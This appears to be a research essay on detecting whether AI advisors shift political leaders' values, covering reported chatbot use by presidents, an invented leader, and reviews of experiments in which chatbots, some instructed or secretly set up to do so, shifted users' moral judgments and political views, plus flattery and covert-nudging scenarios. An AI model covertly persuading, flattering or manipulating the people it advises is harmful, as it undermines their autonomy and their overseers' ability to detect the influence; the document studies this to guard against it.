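# Detecting When an AI Advisor Has Changed a Leader's Values

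## Leaders who consult AI, and what it means for their values to drift

Heads of government, ministers and legislators have begun to consult AI chatbots in their work. Taking advice from one source every day may change what a person wants, and they may not notice. People have always had this worry about rulers' human favourites, but one AI product can advise many leaders at once, at any hour and mostly out of other people's sight. To detect a change in a leader's values, an observer has to find out whether the leader's priorities have shifted and whether the AI system caused the shift. Two recent cases illustrate how little evidence an observer usually has.

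### Two presidents and their chatbots

In December 2025, Elon Musk met Donald Trump in the Oval Office, a meeting neither side announced. TIME (2026) reported the following October that Trump spent hours of it questioning Grok, Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. At the time of the meeting, US forces were striking Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. In a passage reprinted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), an official who was present remembered Grok describing Maduro as a widely disliked, repressive ruler whose removal would probably please many Venezuelans. In January 2026, Trump ordered the operation that seized Maduro. People celebrated in the streets, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

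It is tempting to conclude that a chatbot talked a president into a military operation. No evidence has emerged that it did, as an AFP report in The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out, and the boat strikes were under way before he asked. Nor does the episode show any change in Trump's values. He asked for a forecast and got one. At most the answer made him surer of a fact. The one change that the officials describe is in his opinion of Grok, which would give him a reason to ask again. (Two senior House Democrats have since demanded that he preserve his exchanges with chatbots, as TIME (2026) reported at the end of October.)

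The South Korean case is better documented because the president published it himself. On October 21, 2026, Lee Jae Myung posted on X under the heading "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI model. The opposition had attacked him for bringing the heads of two investigative bodies into cabinet meetings, since the bodies might one day have to investigate him or his government. According to the answer he posted, this objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority. 김 (2026) reported in *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라"* that the answer also called the objection sophistry.

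Lee's opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Yi (2026) collected the results in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. One opposition politician asked whether the arrangement could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and was told that it could create a perception of compromised independence. A second was told that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

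This case does not show changed values either, because Lee held his position before the chatbot gave its answer. He had been calling for the agency chiefs to attend since January, and he posted the chatbot's answer the day after one of them first attended.

Lee's openness is unusual. In *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, Han (2026) reports that Trump confirmed to reporters on Air Force One that he uses AI but, when asked how, answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Outsiders therefore see one posted answer or one official's recollection, while a change of values would have to happen over months of conversations that they do not see.

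### Terms

The *principal* is the decision-maker an advisor serves, such as a head of government. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that the principal consults repeatedly about decisions. Grok would be Trump's AI advisor in this sense if he consulted it daily, but not if he had only one long session with it.

A *value* is a lasting priority that guides choices across many situations, as distinct from a belief about facts. Examples include concern for the lives of foreign civilians and willingness to tolerate hostile newspapers. *Value drift* is any change in the principal's values over time, whatever its cause and whether good or bad. A president who comes to care more about the treatment of prisoners has drifted, even though the word "drift" suggests decay.

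### One changed decision, three explanations

President Irena Dolan, an invented leader, governs a mid-sized democracy with an insurgency in its northern province. She starts consulting an AI advisor in her first week in office and uses it every morning, on budgets, speeches and air strikes. In her first month she refuses any strike that her officers expect to kill more than two civilians. Two years later she approves strikes expected to kill ten. Over the same period she has gone from telling her staff to leave a hostile daily paper alone to backing a bill that would let the government fine newspapers for false reporting about the war.

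Neither shift has to be a change of values, though both look like one from outside. To see why, suppose that Dolan follows a simple rule. Let A be how many more lives she believes a strike will save than the next best option would. Let w be the number of these additional lives she requires for each civilian the strike is expected to kill. She approves the strike if the expected civilian deaths are no more than A divided by w. In her first month, A is 20 and w is 10, so her limit is two expected civilian deaths. At least three changes would each raise that limit to ten.

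| What changed | Lives saved (A) | Lives required per civilian killed (w) | Civilian deaths accepted (A/w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first month) | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Her belief about the facts | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| The circumstances | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Her values | 20 | 2 | 10 |

In the first of these changes, Dolan has come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the insurgency's commanders are far more dangerous than she used to think, though the insurgency itself is the same. In the second, the army has lost a nearby base from which it could arrest most of these commanders. A strike added little when the army had the base, so she now decides differently with the same values. Her values change only in the last row, where she gives less weight to a civilian's life than she did before.

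An observer who knows only which strikes she approved can work out the ratio of A to w, but not either number alone. Two further kinds of evidence help to separate them. The first is how she decides matters that do not involve insurgent commanders. A value guides choices across many situations, so a fall in w should also affect how much compensation she offers bereaved families, or whether she lets food convoys into a besieged town. A belief about the commanders affects only the decisions that depend on it. The second is how she responds to correction. If only her belief had changed, she should return to a limit of two when someone shows her that the figure of 100 is wrong. If she keeps the limit at ten and finds a new reason for it, the belief probably does not explain the higher limit.

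Real leaders don't carry a number like w in their heads, and they often adjust their beliefs to suit what they already want to do, so a new belief can be the first sign of a new value. The distinction still matters for the press bill, which has the same three possible explanations. Dolan may believe the insurgents are paying the newspaper. A court may have struck down the milder law she used to rely on. Or she may care less than she did about leaving her critics free.

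### Three questions for anyone trying to detect drift

Detection involves three questions: whether the leader's values have changed, whether the advisor caused the change, and whether the change is objectionable. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and answering yes to one does not settle the next.

Measuring whether Dolan's values have changed requires some knowledge of what she valued before and a way to rule out the possibilities in the other two rows of the table.

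*Attribution* means showing that the advisor, rather than something else, caused the change. In two years, Dolan has also sat through hundreds of security briefings with generals who favour strikes, visited villages after massacres, been through a bad press campaign and grown older in a job that hardens people. Any of these could have lowered w. An investigator has to estimate what she would want today had she never used the advisor, because nobody can observe that directly.

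Whether the change is objectionable is a moral and political question that measurement alone can't answer. People may object to where a leader has ended up, or to how she got there. Suppose the advisor laid out, fully and fairly, the argument that a state owes more protection to its own villagers than to people living under insurgent control, and Dolan thought it over and accepted it. The advisor would have caused the drift, and some would deplore the result, but this is how people ordinarily persuade each other. Now suppose she arrived at the same view because for two years the daily summaries put civilian deaths in the last line, where she rarely read them. Even someone who agrees with her new position would see something wrong with how she reached it. Finding that a leader's values have drifted, or even that the advisor caused the drift, is therefore not enough to show that the change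 is objectionable.

### Drift without a plot

A company or a foreign government could try to steer a leader on purpose. In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), who are his political opponents, argue that designers can make chatbots serve their own commercial, political or personal agendas. In one of their examples, Musk adjusted Grok in 2025 to stop "politically correct" answers, and it then called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler. The example shows that an owner can change what a chatbot tells its users, and that the effect can go well beyond what the owner probably wanted. A leader's values could also drift without any hostile intent, through flattery, selective emphasis or a model's ordinary leanings.

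Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model flattery mathematically. Their AI system knows more than the user about some fact that matters to the user's choice, and its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so its advice tilts toward what the user would like to believe. Users who recognize the tilt discount the predictable part of it, but they still learn less because the answers vary less with the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their factual beliefs shift toward their political preferences. The distortion matters least when people already believe what they would like to believe, and most when they don't. On this account, a hawk who is sure that strikes work is less exposed than Dolan would be if she wished they worked but doubted it.

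That model describes a change in belief, the second row of the table, rather than value drift, the last row. It doesn't explain how the first could lead to the second. Perhaps a leader who hears every week that her harsh decisions were justified gets used to making them. This is a plausible conjecture, but experiments are needed to determine how strong the effect is.

A briefing can influence a leader through selective emphasis even when every sentence in it is true. In *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at an agency, argues that AI now influences leaders through the way it frames a problem as well as through its answers, because the frame determines which possibilities they see. Dolan's morning note, for example, could open with "three options for striking the commander" or "three options for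 protecting the district". Dobra-Kiel does not measure how framing affects leaders' values.

A model's ordinary leanings are easier to document. In the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign, researchers asked five AI models from three companies which party various invented voters should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. The researchers trace this to the sources the models could reach. One of them explains in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign websites stay open, and their text enters the models as if it were neutral data. Models designed to avoid charges of bias then repeat the campaigns' claims instead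 of judging them, so a model can favour a party without anyone intending it.

The experiment concerned voting advice and did not test whether anyone's values moved. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) recommends trying several independent models, preferably from different countries and drawing on different bodies of knowledge. The Japanese result suggests that these differences matter more than simply using several models, because a user who switched between these five would have found them in agreement.

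An AI advisor may also give a leader little except her own assumptions. Her values can still drift, because a leader's assumptions rarely all point the same way. If they did, her values would go uncorrected but wouldn't change. Suppose Dolan is irritated by the newspapers but also committed to leaving them alone. If she brings her irritation to the advisor more often than her commitment, the advisor will mostly repeat the irritation back to her, better phrased. Her values would then drift in a direction she was already inclined to go, and her colleagues could easily think she was just showing the character she'd always had.

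### Why a leader's drift matters more than an ordinary user's

If Dolan grows more tolerant of civilian deaths in a distant war, each strike she approves may kill five times as many people as before. The same change in an ordinary user affects how they vote and what they say in some conversations.

Dolan is also harder to correct. Bryson argues that the more powerful people are, the more important it is that a network holds them to account, and she adds that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". Such networks can fail. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how a dictatorship comes to make disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates cannot stop. In the model, repression makes the ruler safer in the short term but makes losing power more dangerous, so the ruler picks staff for loyalty over competence. The paper is about miscalculation under autocracy,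 whereas Dolan faces courts, a parliament and elections. But she also chooses her staff. If she gradually replaces the people who object to her new limit with people who do not, those best placed to notice the drift will be gone. An opposition politician in Seoul made this point as a taunt during the Gemini affair, when he asked where the aides had gone, leaving only the president and a chat window.

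Officials have also traditionally slowed leaders down because leaders need them to carry out orders. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. If that is right, a change in one leader's priorities will change policy faster and more fully.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a future in which AI does most work and a very small group makes all the important decisions, possibly for a long time, because those in power could use AI to entrench themselves. In its fictional scenario, AI systems use "thousands of subtle nudges" to steer a ruling council toward what the executives who control those systems want. The organisation, which advises people on careers, ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but accepts that power might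 stay distributed by default. Dolan's values matter even without such extreme concentration, because a president already commands an air force.

Value drift among ordinary users may well matter more in total than any one president's, because there are hundreds of millions of them and a slight lean repeated across them all could swing elections. But it is also far easier to study, because researchers can assign thousands of people to use a chatbot and thousands to do without, then compare the averages, in which individual moods and accidents largely cancel out. They can't do this for Dolan, because there is no second Dolan who governed the same country for the same two years without the advisor.

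## What experiments show about AI changing people's values

In 2026, several teams ran randomized experiments in which ordinary people talked with chatbots. They found that a few minutes of conversation can change which values people report as important, or how severely they judge a wrong, and some of these changes were still measurable two weeks later. There is much less evidence that these changes affect people's choices across many situations, as value drift would.

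### A neutral chatbot and a short-lived shift

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots that were supposed to take no side. Each of their 200 US participants read three dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where the poster's partner liked to live. After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

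Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers told all three chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the question.

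The questionnaire consists of short portraits of people, which participants rate from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The portraits cover four groups of values: openness to change (O), such as independence; self-enhancement (E), such as achievement and power; conservation (C), such as security and tradition; and self-transcendence (T), which is concern for others. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that people who rate everything highly would not appear to value everything more. They then calculated a single score:

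personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

The multipliers are the numbers of portraits in each group, and a score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values.

Personal focus rose 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than among the readers, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary, gives effect sizes (*d*) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Shifts of these sizes would take someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. The rise came mainly from self-enhancement. Participants rated achievement and power higher, while their raw ratings for concern for others changed little.

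By the third dilemma, the chatbot groups were within 0.1 points of the readers, and the differences were not statistically significant. About a third of the gap closed because the readers' scores had gradually risen. The chatbot users still scored higher than they had at the start, so without the readers for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken a general rise for a lasting effect of the chatbots. Someone who observes only Dolan has no comparison group and could make the same mistake.

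A shift that disappears within one task is too brief to count as value drift. Rahman and colleagues compare it to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass needle. It could still matter to a leader who makes decisions soon after taking advice. If Dolan approved strikes right after her morning session, such a shift could affect her decisions every day for two years and vanish soon after she gave up the advisor. Her record of strikes alone would not distinguish it from a change of values.

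The cause of the shift is unclear. The chatbot users spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers, so the extra time to think may explain part of it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the three models all lean toward the individualist values of rich Western countries. The participants also reused words from their conversations in the advice they wrote, although this did not explain who shifted.

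*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI model moved British adults' political opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a static message from the same model. A leader who argues with her AI advisor may therefore be influenced more than one who only reads its memos.

### Chatbots with instructions to change moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, told a chatbot which way to push participants' moral judgments. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong (average age 23) and had them rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

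For each of eight acts, participants gave a rating, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

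| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row includes only 26 people because the others had rated no act low enough for the chatbot to argue for judging it more severely. Many of the same people thus became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, which affects how much we can conclude from a leader's later endorsement of her new views.

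Teng and colleagues report puzzling effect sizes. Their *d* is only 0.18 for the overall effect right after the conversation, but 0.74 to 1.58 when they analyse the two directions separately. A calculation error probably explains most of this. In a before-and-after comparison, *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The stricter ratings rose by 1.25 points, with a reported *d* of 1.58. If 1.58 is actually the standard deviation, *d* is 0.79, which gives the p-value in the paper. The same correction closely reproduces the other p-values for the two directions and puts those effects between about 0.5 and 0.8. The paper's t-values imply overall effects of about 0.49 right after the conversation and 0.31 two weeks later.

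The correction also undermines the paper's most striking claim, that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The corrected effect for stricter judgments falls from 0.79 to 0.65 over that period, and the corrected effect for lenient judgments stays at about 0.6. Teng and colleagues themselves found no significant difference between the ratings right after the conversation and those two weeks later.

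Regression to the mean could also explain some of the change, because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move even without a chatbot. Someone who gives an act an 8 on impulse will probably rate it lower the next time. To check, Teng and colleagues split the acts from the neutral condition into those with high and low first ratings. Right after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued against had moved, so the immediate effect looks real.

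The two-week result is less certain. Over that time, high ratings in the neutral condition fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, and they do not report how much of it remained.

Even if the effect lasted in full, it would be a change in how people judge particular acts, which is narrower than a change in values. Right after the conversation, the chatbot had a modest overall effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved. Two weeks later, that effect was no longer detectable. If Dolan came to judge a deadly air strike less harshly, she might still punish the officer who ordered it just as severely.

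### From moral dilemmas to policy views

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's morality more generally. They built a deontological version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reasoned from moral rules such as a prohibition on killing, and a utilitarian version, which reasoned from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone.

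In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act would do too little good to justify it. Comparing the two halves lets researchers separate a person's concern for consequences from their resistance to doing harm. Suppose someone rejects 9 out of 10 harmful acts when the benefit is small, but only 5 out of 10 when it is large. The two scores are then:

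- utilitarian inclination: U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4
- deontological inclination: D = 0.5/(1 − U) = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83

U measures how much the benefits sway her, and D measures how often she rejects the harm when the benefits don't sway her. This is closer to Dolan's situation than a rating of office nepotism is, because an air strike that kills civilians to save a larger number of people is the same kind of dilemma.

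Each chatbot moved people toward its own principles. On a standardized scale, the average deontological score in the rule-based group rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and had fallen to 0.37 two weeks later. The average utilitarian score in the other group rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and had fallen to 0.44 after the same interval. About 70 percent of the first shift and 80 percent of the second remained. This experiment had no group without a chatbot, but retaking the test can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

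Memory might explain some of the persistence, because participants had discussed the same dilemmas the researchers scored them on. They could have remembered their answers and repeated them two weeks later without having adopted any general principle. The second experiment is more informative because it tested views on topics the chatbots had not been set to discuss. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 people in the United States to the rule-based chatbot, the consequence-based chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion freedom, firearm restrictions, government surveillance and the torture of terrorists.

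Both chatbots changed moral inclinations again, with a *d* of 0.77 for the rule-based one and 0.67 for the consequence-based one, compared with no chatbot. Only the rule-based shift consistently affected people's views on policy. The researchers estimate that people's stronger deontological inclination lowered their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies, and their willingness to vote for all 11, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies came from both left and right, but all were new. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on not breaking moral rules become reluctant to endorse any change that might break one. People who focus on consequences may still disagree about what the consequences will be, which could be why the consequence-based chatbot had no consistent effect.

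These estimates are weaker evidence than the shifts themselves because they combine the chatbot's effect on people's moral inclinations, which was tested by randomization, with a correlation between those inclinations and policy views. The policy questions also came in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect on policy views lasted.

Still, the result suggests that someone watching a leader's policies could miss a change in her values. Dolan's moral reasoning could change substantially while her positions on most issues stayed the same. Or she could start rejecting proposals from every side, and her colleagues might attribute this to the caution that comes with experience.

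### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These experiments exposed people to concentrated moral discussion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. Over the next eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally, the chatbot secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

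The hidden campaign moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against participants' views moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation about 21 percent. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden campaign's effect built up over time.

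One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Ordinary users mostly don't ask about politics, but Dolan's job is politics and she discusses budgets and air strikes with her advisor every morning, so she would not have this protection.

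More reassuringly, participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that passing mentions are too weak to have much effect. In the hidden campaign, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. An advisor that discusses a war with a president at length is more like the open conversation, so the hidden campaign's tiny effect is a poor guide to how much the president's values could change.

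The effect also seems to be larger when the conversation is more recent. It was an estimated 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations left an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had such an opening within a week. Velez and colleagues caution against treating these comparisons as causal, since the groups depend on what participants chose to talk about. But the pattern fits a shift that fades over time, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

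### Whether people notice

A leader might not notice that her advisor is biased, or she might notice the bias but not its effect on her. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues looked for both kinds of awareness in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Some of the roughly 2,500 participants wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased toward one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

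Participants who saw biased AI autocomplete suggestions moved about half a point toward the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5, even when they did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed, Scientific American reports. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterward, but neither reduced the shift, according to Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on the study.

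The experiment followed one described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to agree with the assistant in their text, and were more likely to say afterward that they held the same opinion. The two studies are strong evidence that people can absorb a view while they write, though a view on one issue is an attitude rather than a value.

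Other experiments found that warnings do help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers gave some people a general warning before a conversation with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with AI help and then without it, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes made them less likely to pick up its bias. Perhaps warnings work better when people face a distinct argument or recommendation they can question than when autocomplete adds words to a sentence they are already writing. If so, a warning from Dolan's staff could help her with her advisor's recommendations but might do little for the speeches she drafts with it.

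Teng and colleagues also conclude that their participants were unaware of the influence, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers asked participants how likeable and how convincing each chatbot was, and the persuasive and neutral chatbots received similar ratings. They did not ask whether a chatbot had tried to change participants' minds, and people can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot. It is also unclear what participants meant when they rated a conversation about cats and dogs as convincing.

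Ratings of this kind are a poor guide to influence in any case. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their chatbot on seven measures, including trust, intelligence and the quality of its answers. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 percent of the variation in how far participants' values moved, which was not statistically significant. Asking Dolan whether she trusts her advisor or finds it useful would therefore reveal little about whether it has changed her values.

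Velez and colleagues asked participants directly about persuasion. On a five-point scale, people whose chatbot was secretly arguing with them rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias, than people with an ordinary chatbot did. They were also less willing to recommend it. People did notice something on average, but a difference this small only becomes visible across a couple of thousand people, so one user's suspicion would be nearly useless as a warning sign.

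Noticing the persuasion may not help much either. People in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more intent on persuading them, yet their views shifted about ten times as much. A leader who knows that her AI advisor is arguing for something can still be persuaded, much as she can be by a minister.

People may also misjudge how much of their thinking is their own. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely showed more self-serving bias when explaining their right and wrong answers than those the researchers also asked to reflect. If leaders behave similarly, they will tend to remember the advisor's good ideas as their own, and interviewing them could fail to reveal where an idea came from.

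### Leaders, real stakes and months of advice

Most participants in these experiments were online survey-takers, students and ordinary voters. A head of government has spent decades defending political positions, and Velez and colleagues note that the attitudes of politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to change. She also has staff who argue with her, at least at first. But she may consult her AI advisor about the same war several hundred times.

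People with strong convictions can also move away from the position an AI favours. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them around values that favoured a cut and another around values that favoured an increase. On average, people moved toward the side their chatbot favoured. Yet a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase, and these people held their original positions more firmly. The study was exploratory, and more than a third of those recruited did not finish it. If the pattern holds for leaders, an advisor could change a leader's values by provoking her, and an observer who looked only for agreement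 with the advisor would miss the change.

The stakes in most of these experiments were low. Participants advised strangers, judged imaginary wrongdoers or rated policies that nobody was about to enact. An exception is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which people donated more real money to charity after talking with an AI than after talking with professional canvassers. When the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect. Donating once is also a much smaller decision than ordering an air strike. Knowing that people will die might make Dolan examine the advice more carefully, or it might make her more eager for an advisor who tells her that she has no choice.

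The same researchers provide some of the best evidence on how long persuasion lasts. They contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a single conversation about a political issue. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points but was still detectable, while the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

Experiments with daily use are closer to a leader's situation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. This shifted people's preferences about turning to AI for emotional support, even when they had not chosen to use it that way. Such a change in whom people want to confide in need not affect what they think is right. But a president who comes to prefer her AI advisor to her aides will give it more opportunities to influence her other preferences.

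Whether small influences add up over months depends on how much of each one remains when the next occurs. Suppose each morning's conversation moves Dolan by an amount s in the same direction, and a share r of her accumulated shift remains the next morning. Over many mornings, her total shift approaches s/(1 − r). If r is 0, she never moves further than one conversation can take her, but if r is 0.9, she ends up about ten times as far. Real influence would probably weaken as she came to agree with the advisor, so this is only a rough guide. Even so, a weak influence that lasts could change her more than a strong one that fades within hours. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that r is close to 0, while Lyu and colleagues' suggest that it could be much higher. Neither team could measure r, because neither repeated the conversations day after day.

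## Recording the leader's preferences in advance

The most direct way to find out what Dolan valued before the advisor could influence her is to ask her before she starts using it and keep her answers as a *baseline*. Making a baseline takes a leader a few hours, but comparing it with later answers is difficult because people contradict themselves from one week to the next even without an advisor. In one person, this inconsistency is large enough to hide a shift as big as those chatbots produced in experiments.

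### What to record

A good baseline combines a questionnaire about general values, a series of hard choices and Dolan's written reasons for them.

An obvious questionnaire to use is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which Rahman and colleagues used. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who created it, describes it in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021). It measures 19 values with 57 one-sentence portraits and takes most people four to eight minutes. For air strikes, the relevant values include "protection for all people" and the safety of society. For the press bill, they include tolerance and control over others.

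The portraits mention no particular setting, since a value should hold across situations, but researchers can reword the instructions for one setting, such as work. Dolan should answer once as herself and once as president, because she could stay gentle in private while coming to believe that a president shouldn't be.

People tend to rate nearly every value as important. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* by showing people 21 sets of five values and asking them to pick the most and least important in each set, so nobody could put everything first. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* found that this method also gives more consistent results than ranking when people repeat it.

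None of these answers would reveal how many civilian deaths Dolan is willing to accept. For that, she has to choose between specific options.

### Choices with the facts fixed

Each choice comes on a card with facts that Dolan has to take as given. One card might describe a strike that will kill an insurgent commander whose men would otherwise kill 40 villagers this year. Nobody can arrest him, and the strike will also kill civilians. Dolan says whether she would approve the strike at several civilian death tolls, from 1 to 30. In her first month, when she requires ten lives saved for each civilian killed, she approves it at four civilian deaths and refuses it at five. An observer can work out from these two answers that her requirement, w, is between 8 and 10.

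This calculation would not work with her real decisions, because they also depend on A, the number of lives she believes a strike will save. The card sets A at 40. If she comes to believe that commanders are far more dangerous than she had thought, she will approve more real strikes, but her limit on the card should stay at four. The limit should also stay the same if the army loses the base from which it could arrest commanders, because the card already rules out an arrest. If the limit rises to 20, w has fallen to 2, which means her values have changed. For the press bill, a card could state that the insurgents are not paying the newspaper and that the milder law is still in force.

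This works only if Dolan accepts the facts on the card. After two years of briefings, she may be unable to believe that a commander would kill only 40 people, and may answer as if he would kill 200. The examiner can ask her how many deaths she had in mind. A better check is to pose the same trade-off without insurgents, so that a new belief about them can't raise her limit. For example, the examiner could ask how many people on the farms below she would drown by opening a floodgate to save 40 people in a town.

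Choices also don't show why someone made them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fundamental limitation of learning people's preferences from choices alone. Dolan should therefore write a few sentences explaining her choice on each difficult card. Suppose she first refuses a strike because "these are our own citizens" and later approves it because "they know whom they are sheltering". She may have come to believe that the villagers are complicit, or she may have believed it all along and started to hold it against them. An examiner who has her reasons can at least ask her which it was. Written reasons are an imperfect guide, since participants' accounts of what mattered to them in the study did not always match the weights inferred from their choices.

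### Sealing the record and testing again

Dolan should answer before she first uses the advisor, and on several days, so that one bad mood doesn't affect the whole record. If she already uses chatbots, her baseline will include any influence they have had, but it can still reveal later changes.

The leader then needs to seal her answers so that neither she nor her opponents can rewrite them. One way is to compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. She publishes the hash that day and leaves the file with a court or notary. Years later, anyone who opens the file can recompute the hash and check it against the published one. The file should also name the few scores that will count as evidence and how far they would have to move. Otherwise an opponent could search through 19 values for one that happened to shift.

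Dolan needs new questions for the retest, or she may repeat the answers she remembers. Rahman and colleagues split the PVQ-RR into three forms of 19 portraits, one for each value, and first tried them on 100 people. People who scored high on one form generally scored high on the others (the average correlation was 0.79). But average scores for openness to change and self-enhancement differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the chatbots moved people's personal focus. To deal with this, the researchers gave the forms to different people in different orders. With only one leader, an examiner would have to measure the differences between forms in other people and subtract them, or have Dolan answer all three forms each time.

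She should take the retest without AI help and on a day when she hasn't consulted the advisor. Otherwise it could pick up a brief shift like the one Rahman and colleagues found. The same researchers note that just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, so the test itself might also affect her answers.

### How often people reverse themselves

Keswani and colleagues provide a good indication of how consistent Dolan's choices might be if nobody influenced her. Their participants decided which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart.

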